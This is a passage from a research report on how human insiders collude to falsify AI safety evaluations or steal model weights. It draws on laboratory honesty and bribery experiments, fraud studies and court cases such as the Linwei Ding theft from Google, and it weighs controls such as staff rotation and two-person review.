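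Partners strongly influenced each other. Leib and colleagues looked at the dice games in which both players gained equally, and found that 18 per cent of first players and 33 per cent of second players told the most profitable lie in every round. If partners had acted independently, both would have done so in about 6 per cent of pairs (0.18 × 0.33). The actual share was about 12 per cent, because 68 per cent of second players lied this way when the first player did. Lying also increased as the games went on.

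People can stop deciding independently after a few rounds in which one of them sees what the other is willing to report, even if they aren't close friends.

Dishonesty also depends on who the partners are. In a 2021 experiment that Leib and colleagues included, Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu first sorted people by whether they followed rules, then paired people of the same type. Pairs of rule-followers scored 16 per cent, and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41 per cent. Choosing rule-followers as approvers could therefore help, if a developer can identify them.

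### Keeping or changing partners

Colleagues can often choose whom they work with. *Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018) studied this choice with 372 participants in Amsterdam. Each player saw a die roll on a screen, so the experimenters could tell who lied, and the players knew this. Everyone received €3 a round, and partners who reported the same number earned up to €3 more each. Any money a pair gained by lying came out of a planned donation to charity. Over the 30 rounds, some players kept one partner, some had to change partners every three rounds, and some could choose whether to change.

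Liars looked for other liars, and when both partners lied, they asked to separate only 3.5 per cent of the time. Many honest players also preferred to keep dishonest partners. Honest first players asked to switch 46 per cent of the time when their partner never matched their rolls, but only 11 per cent of the time when the partner matched all three, which happens by chance less than once in 200 tries. An honest player could report every roll truthfully and still collect money from the partner's lies. Gross and colleagues call this "ethical free riding".

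They then classified the players who could choose partners by their most common behaviour. About 71 per cent were liars, 19 per cent told the truth but preferred partners who lied, and only 11 per cent told the truth and preferred honest partners. Similarly, an engineer who would never change a test score might like working with an evaluator whose models always pass. Such an engineer does nothing that an investigator could call fraud, but won't report the evaluator either.

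The experiment could not show whether these people would have spoken up if asked, because their only way to protest was to leave, which cost them money. A company can ask each person who handles an evaluation to state in writing what they checked and what they saw. An honest free rider would then have to choose between reporting the problem and lying.

### Staff rotation

In *Staff Rotation* (1999; published in a journal in 2004), Abbink used a bribery game in Bonn to test whether changing partners disrupts secret deals. One player acted as a firm and the other as a public official, although the instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. The firm could send the official up to nine talers, the game's currency, for a fee of two talers. If the official accepted, the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players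 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

If the firm sends six talers and the official makes the corrupt decision, both players end up with 48. But if the official takes the bribe and decides honestly, the official gets 54 and the firm gets 28. The firm cannot enforce the deal, so it has to trust the official. Each accepted bribe also carries a 0.3 per cent chance that both players are thrown out and lose all their earnings. For a pair that exchanges a bribe in all 30 rounds, the total risk is about 9 per cent.

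When Abbink gave players a new random partner in every round, the average offer was 1.7 talers, compared with 2.9 in fixed pairs. The share of corrupt decisions was 14 per cent, compared with 43 per cent. Officials were also less likely to return the favour after receiving an offer. Abbink took the figures for fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with the same game, so he did not randomly assign people to the two conditions. But the difference is large, and later experiments found differences in the same direction.

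In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Staff rotation didn't reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer bad decisions as a result. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were more likely to take a stranger's bribe and give nothing in return. German firms seemed to expect this and offered less.

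Gross and colleagues found much weaker results for forced switching. Switching stopped lying from spreading. With a fixed partner, the odds that someone would lie rose by 39 per cent after the partner lied, but they hardly changed among people who had to keep switching. Liars who had to switch also coordinated less well, and only 9 per cent of their lies earned the maximum, compared with 38 per cent in fixed pairs. But the total a pair gained by lying fell only from €12.08 to €10.23 per three rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only eight independent sessions of forced switching, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

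The two games may differ because of when the colluders get paid. In Abbink's game, the official gives up six talers by making the corrupt decision, and does so out of gratitude or in the hope of another bribe. Rotation removes the prospect of another bribe. In the dice game, both players profit as soon as the numbers match, so even strangers who will never meet again have a reason to lie together. Rotating evaluators should therefore work better against favours exchanged over months than against a bonus that everyone receives at launch, which a developer would have to address by changing how it pays staff.

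Abbink also points out that his experiment leaves out the costs of rotation, since officials have to learn new jobs and may need broader training and higher salaries. He gave participants a new partner every round, which no company could do with specialists who need weeks to understand a model.

### When a second decision-maker helps

*Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017) reports a series of games in which senders pass a message to a receiver. Two senders acting together were more willing than a single sender to harm the receiver for their own benefit, contrary to many organisations' assumption that two people will be more honest than one. Pairs were more willing to do so both when the harmful message was a lie and when it was honest but unfavourable, so the second person did more than make lying easier. Behnk and colleagues suggest that people feel less responsible when they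 share a decision.

Jan Schikora reported a similar result in 2011 from a bribery experiment on the "four-eyes principle", the rule that two officials must decide together. Introducing the rule increased corruption, which he attributed mainly to how groups make decisions.

Requiring a second evaluator to agree could make a dangerous model more likely to pass. Suppose 30 per cent of evaluators would pass such a model for a favour. If two must agree and each decides independently, the chance that both are willing is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). If sharing the blame makes each of them more willing, the requirement still helps until the share of willing evaluators reaches about 55 per cent, above which two evaluators are worse than one (0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30). If the second usually follows the first, the requirement can fail well below 55 per cent.

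How two people decide may therefore matter more than the fact that there are two of them. In the experiments that Leib and colleagues pooled, groups that made one joint decision scored 50 per cent, while groups whose members decided in turn scored 33 per cent. The gap fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for other differences between the tasks. Deciding in turn isn't enough to prevent lying either. In the matching dice task, B saw A's number before reporting and lied freely.

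A second evaluator should help most when she doesn't know the first one's conclusion, has her own access to the test records, gains nothing if the model passes, and has to sign for her own findings. If the two evaluators meet to agree on a single verdict and share a launch bonus, their conditions closely resemble those in which volunteers lied most. These recommendations combine results from different experiments, none of which tested all of them together.

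The experiments on shared profits apply less to theft of model weights than to falsified evaluations. A whole team may benefit from the same false result without anyone having to offer a bribe. The people who approve a transfer of weights don't usually earn anything from it, so a thief has to persuade or pay them.

### Reporting and leniency

Leib and colleagues left out of their meta-analysis every experiment in which lying was punished, because they wanted to study people's motives when they had no fear of being caught. Their results therefore can't show how well the threat of punishment deters lying. In an article for Scientific American, Leib recommends forgiving people for their part in wrongdoing if they come forward, and acting on small lies before they spread. Both ideas fit the finding that dishonesty is contagious, but the meta-analysis didn't test either.

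In a price-fixing experiment published in 2012, Maria Bigoni and colleagues tested leniency for cartel members who reported their cartel. Fines alone discouraged cartels from forming, and adding leniency discouraged them further, so the fear of betrayal outweighed the appeal of a lighter penalty when people were deciding whether to join. However, the cartels that still formed under leniency were more stable. When the experimenters also paid a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. Unlike two friends on an evaluation team, though, cartel members are rivals who gain by undercutting one another.

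### From students to AI developers

The sums in these experiments are small. Across the pooled versions, the most a group could gain by lying averaged about $16, while an AI team might share a bonus of many thousands. In tasks where players reported in turn, each additional dollar raised the score by 1.3 percentage points, but the other kinds of task showed no such effect, and doubling the payoffs in Nottingham had no effect either. These results can't show how people would respond to a life-changing payment. A large enough bribe may tempt people who would never bother to lie for €6, and the seriousness of the act may deter people who lied because it was only a game.

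The penalties are just as unrealistic. Players in Abbink's game could lose at most an afternoon's earnings, about 36 marks on average, while an engineer who steals weights risks prison and the loss of a career. Still, Abbink reports that adding the 0.3 per cent risk significantly reduced bribery in the earlier experiment with fixed pairs. A small chance of losing everything can affect people's behaviour, at least when they know about it.

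Students in a laboratory also have no professional reputation to protect and no duty to the people they deceive. Leib and colleagues found an average score of 47 per cent in laboratory experiments and 13 per cent in field experiments. People might be more honest outside the laboratory, although most of the field experiments used the same kinds of game in a different place. Only two versions recorded everyday behaviour, that of pairs of restaurant diners who received too much change. People who sign up for paid experiments may also care more about money than others. The field figure is a good reason to doubt that 78 per cent of evaluators would lie if given the chance, but it isn't an estimate of how many would.

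The differences between conditions probably carry over to AI developers better than the overall levels of lying, because the experiments assigned participants at random. If two engineers who worked together for years falsify a test, an investigator can't easily tell whether one corrupted the other or whether two dishonest people sought each other out. The dice experiments separate these explanations. Weisel and Shalvi chose the pairs, so when B lied more with a dishonest A, something that happened during the game must have caused it. Gross and colleagues then let people choose their partners and found that liars also seek each other out. A developer that keeps teams together for years and lets their members pick their own reviewers is exposed to both effects.

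A developer could run a more realistic test on its own staff by planting errors in practice evaluations and assigning each evaluation at random to one reviewer, two who confer, or two who work separately. It could then compare how many errors the reviewers report under each arrangement. This would measure carelessness and deference to colleagues more than corruption, because nobody would be offering a bribe. But it would use professionals, real test records and the company's own review rules, none of which were used in the dice games.

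## Interviews and case files: how accomplices are recruited, trusted and covered for

In the dice and bribery games, the experimenters supplied the partners, and nobody risked prison by approaching one. Real offenders have to find their own accomplices and then keep them quiet, sometimes for years. The evidence on how they do this comes from interviews with prisoners, files on insiders who stole trade secrets, records of price-fixing cases and surveys of fraud investigators. Almost all of it concerns money or trade secrets, and very little concerns AI.

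### What holds a group of fraudsters together

*The Ties that Bind* (Free and Murphy, 2015) examines the accounts of 37 people who committed fraud with at least one other person. Their crimes included false company accounts, insider trading, credit card fraud and money laundering. The researchers had not planned to study collusion. Pamela Murphy recalls in QSB Insight's *Partners in White Collar Crime* that they interviewed 63 people in three US federal prisons about the "fraud triangle", the standard account of fraud as a product of pressure, opportunity and a way to justify the act. Almost 60 per cent of the prisoners talked about involving others, which the fraud triangle mostly ignores.

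Free and Murphy sorted the groups by who mainly benefited and by what bonded the members. Of the 37 interviewees, 21 had an "individual-serving functional" bond, meaning they worked together because it was useful to each of them. One might have private information and another the skill to produce fake credit cards. Usually one person suggested the fraud and the others followed. Such partners have little reason to protect each other once the partnership stops being useful, so an offer of leniency should tempt them more than it would tempt friends.

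The other 16 belonged to groups that served an organisation or were based on affection. In the organisation-serving groups, colleagues broke the rules to make their company look better. The recruiter was often a charismatic chief executive who appealed to his followers' pride. He began with an aggressive reading of the accounting rules and later moved to outright fraud. Potential witnesses deliberately ignored the misconduct, which Murphy describes as "walls of silence". In the affective groups, which Murphy calls the saddest cases, people joined because a spouse, relative or close friend was involved, and they stayed silent out of loyalty.

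A falsified safety evaluation that lets a company launch on time would most resemble the organisation-serving frauds. Those involved might never think of themselves as taking a bribe, because they would be helping the company and perhaps protecting their colleagues' jobs. The reward for honest reports proposed in the economic models is designed for someone who compares two sums of money, and it may do less to sway an evaluator who admires the chief executive and believes that a competitor's model would be worse. An engineer who sells model weights fits the individual-serving pattern better, unless the person who approves the transfer is a close friend.

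The same prison research compared convicted fraudsters with people who had resisted pressure to join in. CPA Ontario's *Group Fraud* reports that organisational culture was the most influential factor in the 38 stories of group fraud that the researchers analysed. Including people who resisted makes this finding more informative than interviews with offenders alone, but prisoners have an obvious motive to blame their company's culture. In a later survey of prisoners, witnesses to fraud and auditors, a minority of respondents (39 per cent) said that the organisation had rewarded actions that benefited itself or its staff, without concern for ethics.

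Murphy warns that one small group can behave badly while the rest of the company behaves well. She once worked for an organisation whose managers could recite its ethical principles, but soon found that her own group ignored them, probably without top management knowing. A survey of a whole AI company could miss a problem in a team of six evaluators, particularly if it reports only company-wide averages.

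### Gradual involvement and unwitting help

Free (2019) said in a public lecture, *Rationalising fraud*, that most frauds serious enough to lead to prison started small and grew over several years. Offenders could describe the first occasion in detail, including the day and how they felt, but remembered the later ones as a haze. By then, they had often stopped believing their original excuse.

In *Strain, coping and sustained fraud offending*, Andon and Free (2020) studied how people keep a fraud going. They interviewed 42 Australians convicted of workplace frauds that had each caused losses of more than $100,000. All of them described some strain, such as guilt or fear of discovery. Few could talk about it to anyone except a co-offender, which could make them dependent on that person. One interviewee, who was ill at the time, let her co-offender make all the decisions. An accomplice who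 is this dependent doesn't need to be persuaded again before each new lie.

Gradual involvement also gives people a reason to stay silent. Suppose an evaluator removes one doubtful question from a test, and a colleague approves the change without much thought. Next time the evaluator removes three. When the evaluator eventually drops every question the model answered dangerously, the colleague can't report it without explaining the earlier approvals. Reporting gets harder with each approval, so a company that wants to hear about such changes should make it easy to admit a careless approval. If it treats the first approval as seriously as the last, the colleague has more reason to keep covering for the evaluator.

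Prior ties help at the beginning, before accomplices share any guilt. Maulidi and Muftah Ali (2025), in *A discussion of co-offending behaviours, social bonds and implications for auditing practice*, argue that people are less likely to join a fraud when they are unsure that a partner is dishonest, because an honest partner may expose them. Years of friendship reduce this risk, which also drives the recruitment arithmetic. They also argue that one person's fraud makes the next person's more likely, so similar organisations can settle at very different levels of dishonesty. They interviewed several civil servants in one Indonesian regional government, but these conclusions are largely theoretical and don't show how often the mechanism operates.

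They also concluded from their interviews that association and reward alone don't predict who joins, and that people also need a justification they have already learned. Their example is a junior employee who watches a manager manipulate financial data to protect the organisation and starts to reason the same way.

Some people help a fraud without knowing it. Murphy notes that groups bring in people who are unaware of the fraud or don't fully understand what they are joining. Others help just by knowing too little to suspect anything. One of Andon and Free's interviewees worked in one town, lived in another and kept her family at a distance from both. Her colleagues didn't know how she lived, and the people who did know had no idea where she worked, so nobody could work out that her salary couldn't pay for it.

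At an AI developer, an engineer might test whichever version of the model a colleague supplied, and a writer might summarise the scores without seeing the answers behind them. Both would be honest, but their work would make a false result look more credible. They also pose a danger to the people falsifying the result, because they have nothing to hide. If the company records which model file was tested, an investigator can ask the engineer about it and expect a straight answer.

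Many of Andon and Free's interviewees were surprised that their colleagues hadn't noticed anything. The interviewees had worked long hours alone and avoided taking leave, for fear that a stand-in would find something. Murphy recommends compulsory holidays during which someone else does the job. This seems more useful than treating long hours as a warning sign, which would throw suspicion on much of an AI company's staff.

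### Insiders who steal alone and insiders who recruit

Researchers in the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University have collected files on hundreds of computer crimes by insiders. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues analysed 35 cases of stolen intellectual property in detail in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (2009). Nearly all the programme's computer sabotage cases had followed one pattern, but the thefts didn't fit a single pattern. The CERT researchers describe two overlapping patterns of theft in a chapter of their guide to insider threats, which InformIT published online.

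The "entitled independent" acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or a side business. These people often helped create what they took and felt they owned it. The "ambitious leader" recruits other insiders to steal for some larger purpose. They then leave together, often to join or start a competitor. The security company Securonix's *Insider Threat Profile Case Study* describes the leader as a strong performer with wide access who is less likely to seem dissatisfied.

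How common the leaders are matters for AI developers, but estimates differ. The CERT researchers put the split at about 50/50, whereas Securonix says leaders made up roughly one in five of the Carnegie Mellon cases. CERT's figure deserves more weight because the cases are its own. But an even split of 35 cases would put only 17 or 18 in each pattern, so reclassifying a handful would change the proportions considerably. A thief who got a small favour from one colleague, for example, could plausibly fit either pattern.

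A two-person rule forces an entitled independent, who may be good at little besides the technical work, to recruit an accomplice as an ambitious leader would. Some resentful engineers would give up at that point, since organising a crime is a much bigger step than complaining about an employer. The rule is less effective against someone who already leads a loyal team and can ask its members for access that he doesn't have.

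CERT also found that thefts cluster around resignations, and many of the insiders took at least some of the material within a month of leaving. A company can therefore learn a lot by reviewing a departing employee's downloads from the previous weeks. This check is less effective against groups. An ambitious leader needs time to plan and recruit, so the copying may begin well before anyone gives notice, and the person who copies the material may not be the one who leaves. But when several members of a team resign together and join the same firm, their former employer has good reason to review all their records together. Reviews prompted by resignations would not cover a spy who copies model weights and stays in his job.

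### Secrecy and coordination in price-fixing networks

Many conspiring groups need to keep exchanging information after they have formed, and each exchange creates a possible witness. Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner (1993) studied this problem in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, using records of price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s. The wider case involved 40 manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, and more than 20 product lines, according to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. Baker and Faulkner reconstructed who had dealt with whom in three of the conspiracies, in switchgear, transformers and turbines.

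Conspirators face a trade-off between passing messages quickly and limiting how many others each member can name. Suppose there are ten of them. If nine deal only with one organiser, just nine of the 45 possible pairs are in contact, and any message arrives in at most two steps. But the organiser can name everybody, and everybody can name the organiser. If the ten pass messages along a line instead, there are still nine pairs in contact, and nobody can name more than two others. But a message from one end to the other takes nine steps, and one person dropping out can split the group in two.

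Laboratory studies of legitimate groups had found that simple problems are best handled through a central organiser, and complicated ones by letting everyone talk to everyone. Baker and Faulkner found the reverse among the price-fixers. Switchgear and transformers were fairly standard products, and the networks that fixed their prices were decentralised. The switchgear conspirators could use a prearranged rota to decide who would submit the low bid. Turbines were built to order, so each bid required more discussion, and that network was centralised. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment shaped the networks more than efficiency did, but that complicated work limited how far the conspirators could decentralise.

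*How a cartel operates* (Ponce and Roldán, 2017) found similarly limited contact in another industry, using European Commission data to map communication among makers of graphite electrodes. The cartel was decentralised, and relatively few of the possible pairs communicated, perhaps to preserve secrecy. Senior people still played the key part in organising meetings.

The electrical conspiracies were exposed after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, complained that supposedly secret bids were identical. Prosecutors later obtained one participant's notes of the meetings. The defendants included several vice-presidents of the two largest firms, according to Geis in *White Collar Crime*. On 6 February 1961 a judge in Philadelphia jailed seven executives, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million, as Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment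 Conspiracy* recounts. Customers who had paid too much then sued for far more than the fines. Baker and Faulkner found that people with more direct contacts in the network were more likely to be found guilty, presumably because more fellow conspirators could testify against them.

People who steal weights can keep their network small. Falsifiers need more contact with one another, especially if the evaluation is complicated, because they have to keep defending their result. Customers noticed the price-fixing because the bids matched too well. Colluding evaluators could be exposed the same way if their supposedly independent scores agreed more closely than honest test results normally do.

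### What fraud examiners report

The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. Its members described 2,402 frauds in 143 countries and territories for *Occupational Fraud 2026*, and 49 per cent of these frauds involved more than one perpetrator.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Average loss | Median time to detection |
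|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $696,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $1,490,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $2,798,000 | 12 months |

Groups cause much larger losses, partly because more people are sharing the money. Dividing the median loss by the number of people gives $62,500 each for a pair, barely more than a lone fraudster takes, and $108,000 each for a group of three. The figure is lower for larger groups. ACFE suggests that colluders do more damage partly because they can get around controls together. Big schemes may also require more people, in which case collusion would be a result of the fraud's size as well as a cause.

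The last column is more surprising, since the typical fraud in the ACFE cases lasted a year however many people took part. Under Grimes's formula, three people who might each give away a secret would expose it almost three times as fast as one person. Perhaps groups are better at deceiving auditors, and this offsets the risk of having more people who could talk. Whatever the reason, a company shouldn't count on a larger conspiracy to collapse sooner.

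Other employees took part in about half of the collusive cases, and suppliers or customers in most of the rest. The median loss was $200,000 with other employees and at least $240,000 with suppliers or customers. An unusually close association with a supplier or customer was a warning sign in 29 per cent of corruption cases, compared with 17 per cent of all cases. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a friendship between an employee and a contact at an outside testing firm or cloud company.

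Collusion was also more common than average in some of the kinds of fraud that most resemble the risks at AI developers. More than half of financial statement frauds and more than half of thefts of non-cash property involved several people. In technology companies, 54 per cent of all fraud cases did.

Tips were the most common way frauds came to light, exposing 43 per cent of them. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, and so exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Internal audit found 15 per cent and managers' reviews 13 per cent, while external audits and confessions each accounted for no more than 3 per cent. These figures cover lone fraudsters as well as groups. Free heard much the same from the prisoners he interviewed, whose frauds had surfaced through tip-offs, confessions and questions from managers. Nearly all their employers had regular audits, but he could recall only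 two cases in which an auditor had found the fraud.

Employees who bypassed the formal channels most often went first to their direct supervisor (32 per cent of cases). That works badly if the supervisor is one of the colluders. An evaluator who suspects her manager of altering a result needs to know in advance whom else she can tell.

The ACFE figures apply better to theft than to falsified evaluations. The ACFE's definition of fraud, like CISA's definition of an insider threat, covers only harm to the employer, so a test falsified for the company's benefit would not normally count as fraud.

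### The groups that nobody caught

Every source here shares a basic weakness in that it covers only groups that were caught. Two friends who stole a design 20 years ago and never told anyone would not appear in any prison interview or case file. The most successful conspirators may differ from the rest in the ways that matter, such as how well they chose their partners.

This could greatly distort the ACFE's figure of 49 per cent. If groups are half as likely to be caught as lone fraudsters, the true share of frauds that involve collusion is about 66 per cent. If they are twice as likely to be caught, it is about 32 per cent. The survey contains no evidence of which is closer. The ACFE also asked each investigator to describe their largest recently completed case. Because groups steal more, the survey probably overstates their share of detected frauds.

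Prison interviews leave out still more cases because they reach only people who were convicted. Employers referred only 54 per cent of the ACFE cases to the police, and 72 per cent of those referrals ended in a conviction, so about 39 per cent of the known cases led to one. Of the employers who didn't go to the police, 35 per cent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. An AI developer that discovered a rigged safety test would have strong reason to fear publicity, so its case would be less likely than most to reach a court or a researcher.

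This filtering could also explain some of the findings about bonds between accomplices. Friendship may be the greater danger even though most of Free and Murphy's interviewees had joined forces for convenience. If friends and relatives keep secrets better, they will be underrepresented in prison, and affective groups will look rarer than they are. The prisoners' accounts also need caution, since someone who planned a fraud may prefer to remember being talked into it.

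The case files can therefore show that a method of recruitment exists, and they are useful for finding weaknesses that real groups have exploited. They can't be used to estimate how common such groups are. Nor can they be used to identify which controls stopped a group from forming, because someone who considered approaching a colleague but lost his nerve leaves no file either.

For falsified evaluations, a developer could partly solve this problem by retesting a random sample of old models, including those that had raised no suspicion. If the retest detects half of all false results and finds two in a sample of 100, the best estimate is that about four of the 100 were false. Investigators would still have to separate fraud from error. There is no equivalent check for stolen weights, because the theft leaves the original in place.

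## Court cases and leaks: thefts of AI and chip technology

No group of insiders is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The closest court cases involve chip designs, data-centre software, users' personal data and a hidden recorder. In the two best-known leaks of weights, the developer had already given copies to outsiders. These cases still show what colleagues at technology companies have done to help one another, and how their employers found out.

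### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs AI programs on the company's data-centre chips, which gave him access to confidential material about the software and the chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading Google's files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips.

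Accounts of how much Linwei Ding took differ because prosecutors kept finding more. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the 2025 indictment raised the count to more than 1,000 files, and that the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model weights.

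Google logged file transfers and compared the places where employees scanned their badges with the places where they logged in, but it took 19 months to discover the first uploads. It was alerted on 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. He told a Google investigator that he had uploaded them to keep a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Google searched his earlier activity only after learning, on about 29 December, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It then found the year of uploads in its logs.

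Ding resigned about three weeks after signing the statement that he had no copies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must have made that copy after signing the statement.

Google also checked the entrance cameras at Ding's building and found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. The employee, whom Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes as an intern, said Ding had asked for this. The indictment does not suggest that the intern knew about the files, and scanning the badge may have seemed like covering for a senior colleague on a long holiday.

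This favour resembles a falsified evaluation more than a theft in one respect, because two employees created a false record that their employer relied on. The badge reader checked the card but not who was holding it. A two-person rule has the same weakness if a junior employee will approve a request or lend an account because a senior colleague asks.

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Judge Vince Chhabria refused a new trial in June, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming with a business partner in China. But in August he threw out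 the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, and thought Ding had only later formed a plan to make money from it.

*Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison. The defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. American sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on financial loss, which is hard to prove when the owner still has the original. The loss from stolen weights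 could be hard to prove for the same reason, though prosecutors could base their argument on the cost of training them.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up programme that had invested in it and three companies linked to that programme. China's commerce ministry objected the next day, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

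### Two sisters and a husband

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted two sisters and the elder sister's husband on 14 counts of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Both sisters had worked at Google before moving to another technology company, and the husband worked at a third. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) adds that he had applied to Google several times without success.

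Prosecutors allege that the sisters sent Google files to an outside messaging service, using channels that carried the first names of all three defendants. Jacobs reports in *Former Google engineers charged with stealing Tensor chip trade secrets* that the elder sister allegedly sent more than 300 files and the younger, who was an intern, sent 34. Copies allegedly ended up on personal devices and on work devices at the other two companies. The files concerned processors, including the Tensor chip in Google's Pixel phones, rather than AI models.

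Google's security systems detected the elder sister's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She allegedly signed a statement saying she had shared nothing outside Google. Prosecutors say that over the following months, she and her husband photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential information from Google and his employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she allegedly photographed his work screen about 24 times.

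If the allegations are true, cutting off one member did little to stop the group. Google's response was designed for a single employee at a single company, and Google could not remove her husband's access at another company or recover copies already on the family's devices.

The family would fit Free and Murphy's category of affective groups, which are the least likely to split when a member is offered leniency. In American federal criminal trials, a husband or wife can also usually refuse to testify against the other.

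The alleged method, photography, can capture a valuable set of design documents in a few hundred images, but it would not work for model weights. If each photograph captured 5,000 bytes of a file, copying a one-terabyte model would take 200 million photographs.

Prosecutors have not charged the three with economic espionage. Jacobs notes that prosecutors claim the defendants meant to pass the data to third parties but do not specify whether they did. The defendants are presumed innocent, and no verdict has been reported. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each theft count and 20 years for obstruction over the alleged cover-up.

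### A recorder in a conference room

On 30 September 2026 a team checking OpenAI's San Francisco offices for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports that a bag containing a similar recorder and an OpenAI engineer's wallet and identification turned up in the building on 5 October. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to. The Justice Department says he was not authorised to enter the conference room. The complaint alleges that he planned to plant more recorders and had asked about meeting rooms and calendars, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

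Thirteen days after finding the recorder, OpenAI said it had no indication that the accused had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Google took 21 days after Ding signed his statement to find his earlier uploads, so OpenAI may still revise its account. But the accused worked on the product team, and nothing in the charge suggests that he tried to access the weights.

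By mid-October prosecutors had charged nobody else and had not explained what he intended to do with any recordings. The FBI was still investigating. This would be a case of collusion between an insider and an outsider if he was collecting material for somebody, but not if he acted alone and for himself. Besides technical secrets, recordings of executives might reveal how the company protects its models or which employees are unhappy enough to recruit.

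After OpenAI found the device, it gradually reduced his access to systems and offices and then suspended him, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The company coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

Deciding when to cut off a suspect's access is harder when a company suspects a group. Cutting off the first suspect warns the others, who may destroy evidence or leave the country. Waiting may reveal who the others are, but someone with full access to the weights could finish copying them within minutes. The developer would have to block copying of the weights at once, even if it let the suspects keep their ordinary accounts while investigators watched.

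### Former colleagues in chip-making

People who change jobs know which of their former colleagues might help them. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former engineer at TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and two engineers who had stayed there after he left for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to chipmakers. Prosecutors alleged that he asked the two for confidential details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced, to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win orders.

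TSMC said its routine monitoring had detected unusual activity. Prosecutors asked for prison sentences of 14, 9 and 7 years. In December 2025, they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft.

Reviewing departing employees' downloads, a measure the CERT findings support, would have missed much of this alleged theft because the former engineer made his requests after he left, to colleagues who were staying.

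In South Korea, a former Samsung department head passed the company's 18-nanometre technology to a competitor, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT, which had hired him. A Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2025. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten people, including other former Samsung staff, over the alleged theft of technology for a newer generation of memory chips. They alleged that one researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, and that members of the group had agreed on a coded signal to send if the authorities caught them. Such a signal would help prosecutors show that the members knew they were doing something wrong.

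Thefts of weights may involve groups less often than these cases suggest. No single engineer knows every step in making an advanced chip, so a competitor copying the process gains from hiring several people who each know part of it. A model's weights, by contrast, are complete in one file, so a thief might want help using them but does not need a colleague from another department to supply the rest.

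### Two recruits at Twitter

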